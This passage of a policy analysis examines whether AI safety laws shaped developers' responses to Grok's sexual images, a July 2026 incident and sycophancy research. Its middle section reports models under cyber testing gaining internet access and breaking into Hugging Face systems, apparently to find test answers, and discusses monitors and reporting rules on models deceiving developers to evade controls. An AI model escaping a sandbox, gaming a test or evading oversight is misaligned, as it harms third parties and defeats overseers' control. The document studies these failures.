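xAI already had a policy on severe risks. xAI (2025) had updated it on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with that law. The policy covers two categories of risk. "Malicious use" mainly means weapons of mass destruction, large-scale violence and cyberattacks, and the other category is loss of control. The policy does not mention sexual images.

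It is much more specific about biological and chemical weapons. It describes filters for requests that would help with critical steps in making them, and requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry before release. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training its models to refuse harmful requests, because outside tests had found the models less capable than human professionals.

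The policy that xAI published in August 2025, before SB 53 had passed, already had the same two categories, so SB 53 did not cause xAI to narrow its policy. The law may, however, have given xAI no reason to widen the policy.

The European residual duty did not prevent the scandal either. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code, which mentions non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material as examples for developers to consider. xAI may have decided that these did not qualify as systemic risks, or it may not have considered them. The Commission could not yet enforce the duty, so xAI had little to fear if it looked for risks carelessly.

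xAI also relied on publicity as a safeguard. Its December policy describes Grok's presence on X as a way for the company to observe problems and respond quickly. But that presence also gave the images an audience. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a product review from 22 January, noted that users could post Grok's output publicly on X, where it could go viral. The review rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Public scrutiny did lead to a correction, but only after people had made thousands of images.

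### The European ban on undressing tools

The scandal appears to have led directly to a new law. HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) describes the European ban as the result of the scandal, and UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, also links the ban to it. The EU's Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, about four months after the images appeared. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

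Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) lists three prohibitions. Companies may not

- market an AI system for the purpose of making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material;
- market a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making them;
- use a system to make them.

The second prohibition matters most for a general-purpose product such as Grok, because it makes safeguards a condition of sale. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

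It is too early to judge the ban's effect. On its first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities that enforce the Act. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still in draft and open for comment until January 2027.

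xAI had rewritten its risk policy in the meantime. xAI (2026) dated the new version 30 June and took its four main risks from the European code. It thus added harmful manipulation, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in their compliance frameworks. It also promised to compile a wider list of risks and decide which ones are systemic, following the code's procedure. Sexual images are still not among the four main risks. The rules for accepting risk no longer include the limit of one restricted answer in 20.

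xAI may have been acting against sexual images even though its main list omits them. The ban is in a different part of the AI Act and does not require developers to add the harm to their lists of systemic risks, so these lists are not a reliable guide to everything a company must control.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face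 breach* (2026).

Both short lists included the hazards, and OpenAI had tracked cyber risk voluntarily since 2023. Protection was still inadequate in this case, which suggests that naming a hazard is not enough to secure it.

OpenAI had strong safeguards, but it used many of them only in its products. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied them to these tests. It also had monitors that checked models' reasoning for dangerous behaviour, but they covered only many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work, not these tests.

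The product safeguards might have made a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the same kind of test with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because it is based on the monitors OpenAI was using in August, which it had improved using what it learned from the incident.

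The gap resembles the one in the small SUVs whose makers had strengthened only the driver's side. OpenAI already had useful tools but did not extend them to a closely related setting. In OpenAI's case, both settings involved the same named hazards, so even work on one hazard does not automatically carry over from products to internal tests.

Staff also missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. An alert on 27 June led staff to find more suspicious activity, but they decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, fixed some of the faults and resumed testing. The leaders handling the investigation did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, a warning from an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox never reached the operators.

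Safety work on a named hazard helped create this danger. OpenAI runs cyber evaluations to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need before release, and it reduces the models' safeguards during the tests to measure their abilities accurately. The laws also require developers to assess cyber risk, but OpenAI would almost certainly have run such tests anyway, so the rules did not cause the breach. Still, a rule that calls for more testing of dangerous abilities can increase risk if it does not also require developers to contain the tests.

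### Did the rules apply inside the company?

SB 53 partly covers internal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from developing, using or releasing a model. According to METR, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53. Three of them involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions:

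1. the model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
2. this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
3. the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the breach may have met the first two conditions but was least likely to meet the third, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Even where the duty applies, the developer has to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

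KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to make models deceive their developer. METR also describes the exclusion as applying to tests for deception. Under either reading, OpenAI may not have had to report one of the most serious AI incidents to date.

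European law may have a similar gap. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Commission still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents later in the year. The United States has no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

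OpenAI's compliance framework has limited coverage of internal use and did not clearly apply to the tests either. The July breach arguably qualified, because the models got around human oversight. But the framework's evaluations mainly help OpenAI decide whether a model is safe to release, and the danger in July arose before that decision.

OpenAI tightened its internal controls after the breach. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company also moved staff to security and safety. It gave the incident and Astra's abilities as the reasons, as it had for its August delays.

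Public authorities were investigating by then. In the week of OpenAI's August report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI had begun strengthening its controls before the subpoena, although it could have expected investigations as soon as the breach became public.

### Research that did not wait for a scandal

Even without a public failure to prompt them, developers have sometimes worked on hazards the law had not named. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from October 2023, introduced a way to measure sycophancy 18 months before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and before either of the current short lists existed. xAI's December 2025 policy includes Anthropic's test and cites OpenAI's failed update as an example of the problem.

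Anthropic continued this work in 2026 by examining how people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The results reflect poorly on Anthropic's own product, which is a reason to take the work seriously. But by then a competitor had already failed publicly and faced several lawsuits, so the 2023 paper is the better counterexample.

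Concern about another hazard, loss of control, may have partly motivated even that paper. Some safety researchers worry about sycophancy because it could make a model harder to control, and xAI lists its sycophancy test under loss of control. A lonely user may therefore benefit from research that a company started for a different reason. This resembles spillover, although in 2023 the cause would have been the company's own priorities rather than a rule.

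OpenAI had also studied emotional dependence before its own failure with a flattering update to GPT-4o. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's user forum, links to its research on emotional use of ChatGPT and to a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI did this work without a rule that named dependence, but it had not yet based any launch test on the research when it released the update.

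### Why action seems to follow harm

In all three histories, the clearest change in the developer's behaviour came after public harm. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, months before SB 243 became law. X blocked Grok from undressing people well before the European ban. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such evaluations only after the breach, although both lists had named the hazards about a year earlier.

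A developer can therefore act without a rule, and may still act too late when there is one. The European ban could still improve on the voluntary response to Grok, because it applies to every company and stays in force after press coverage fades. None of the three histories is good evidence of displacement. The gaps in OpenAI's launch tests and xAI's policy existed before SB 53, and there is no record of either company moving people from these harms to the named ones.

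These cases cannot show how often developers neglect hazards. They attracted attention because something went wrong, so the main response unsurprisingly came afterwards. Two of the three involve OpenAI, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its failures. KQED points out that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

A fairer sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the hazards that the European code gave as examples in July 2025. Researchers could follow each hazard for several years, whether or not it caused a scandal, and record when each developer began to test for it.

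| | Flattery and dependence | Sexual images of real people | Agents breaking out of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's earlier work | OpenAI studied emotional reliance but had no launch test for sycophancy | xAI's risk policies of August and December 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control | OpenAI had tracked cyber risk since 2023 but did not run its monitors on these tests |
| Public harm | 24–28 April 2025 | Start of 2026 | July 2026 |
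| Developer's first public response | Rollback from 28 April 2025; new tests promised on 2 May | X blocked the undressing of real people in early 2026 | Disclosure on 21 July 2026; stricter controls by August |
| Rule that names the harm | SB 243, 13 October 2025, for suicide and self-harm but not dependence | EU ban, provisionally agreed in May 2026 | European code, July 2025; SB 53, September 2025 |
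| Rule takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 2 December 2026 | EU duties from August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026; SB 53 from 1 January 2026 |
| Other pressures | Press coverage, and lawsuits from 2025 onwards | International outcry; Common Sense Media's rating on 22 January 2026 | Press coverage; Alabama's subpoena in August 2026; concern about Astra |
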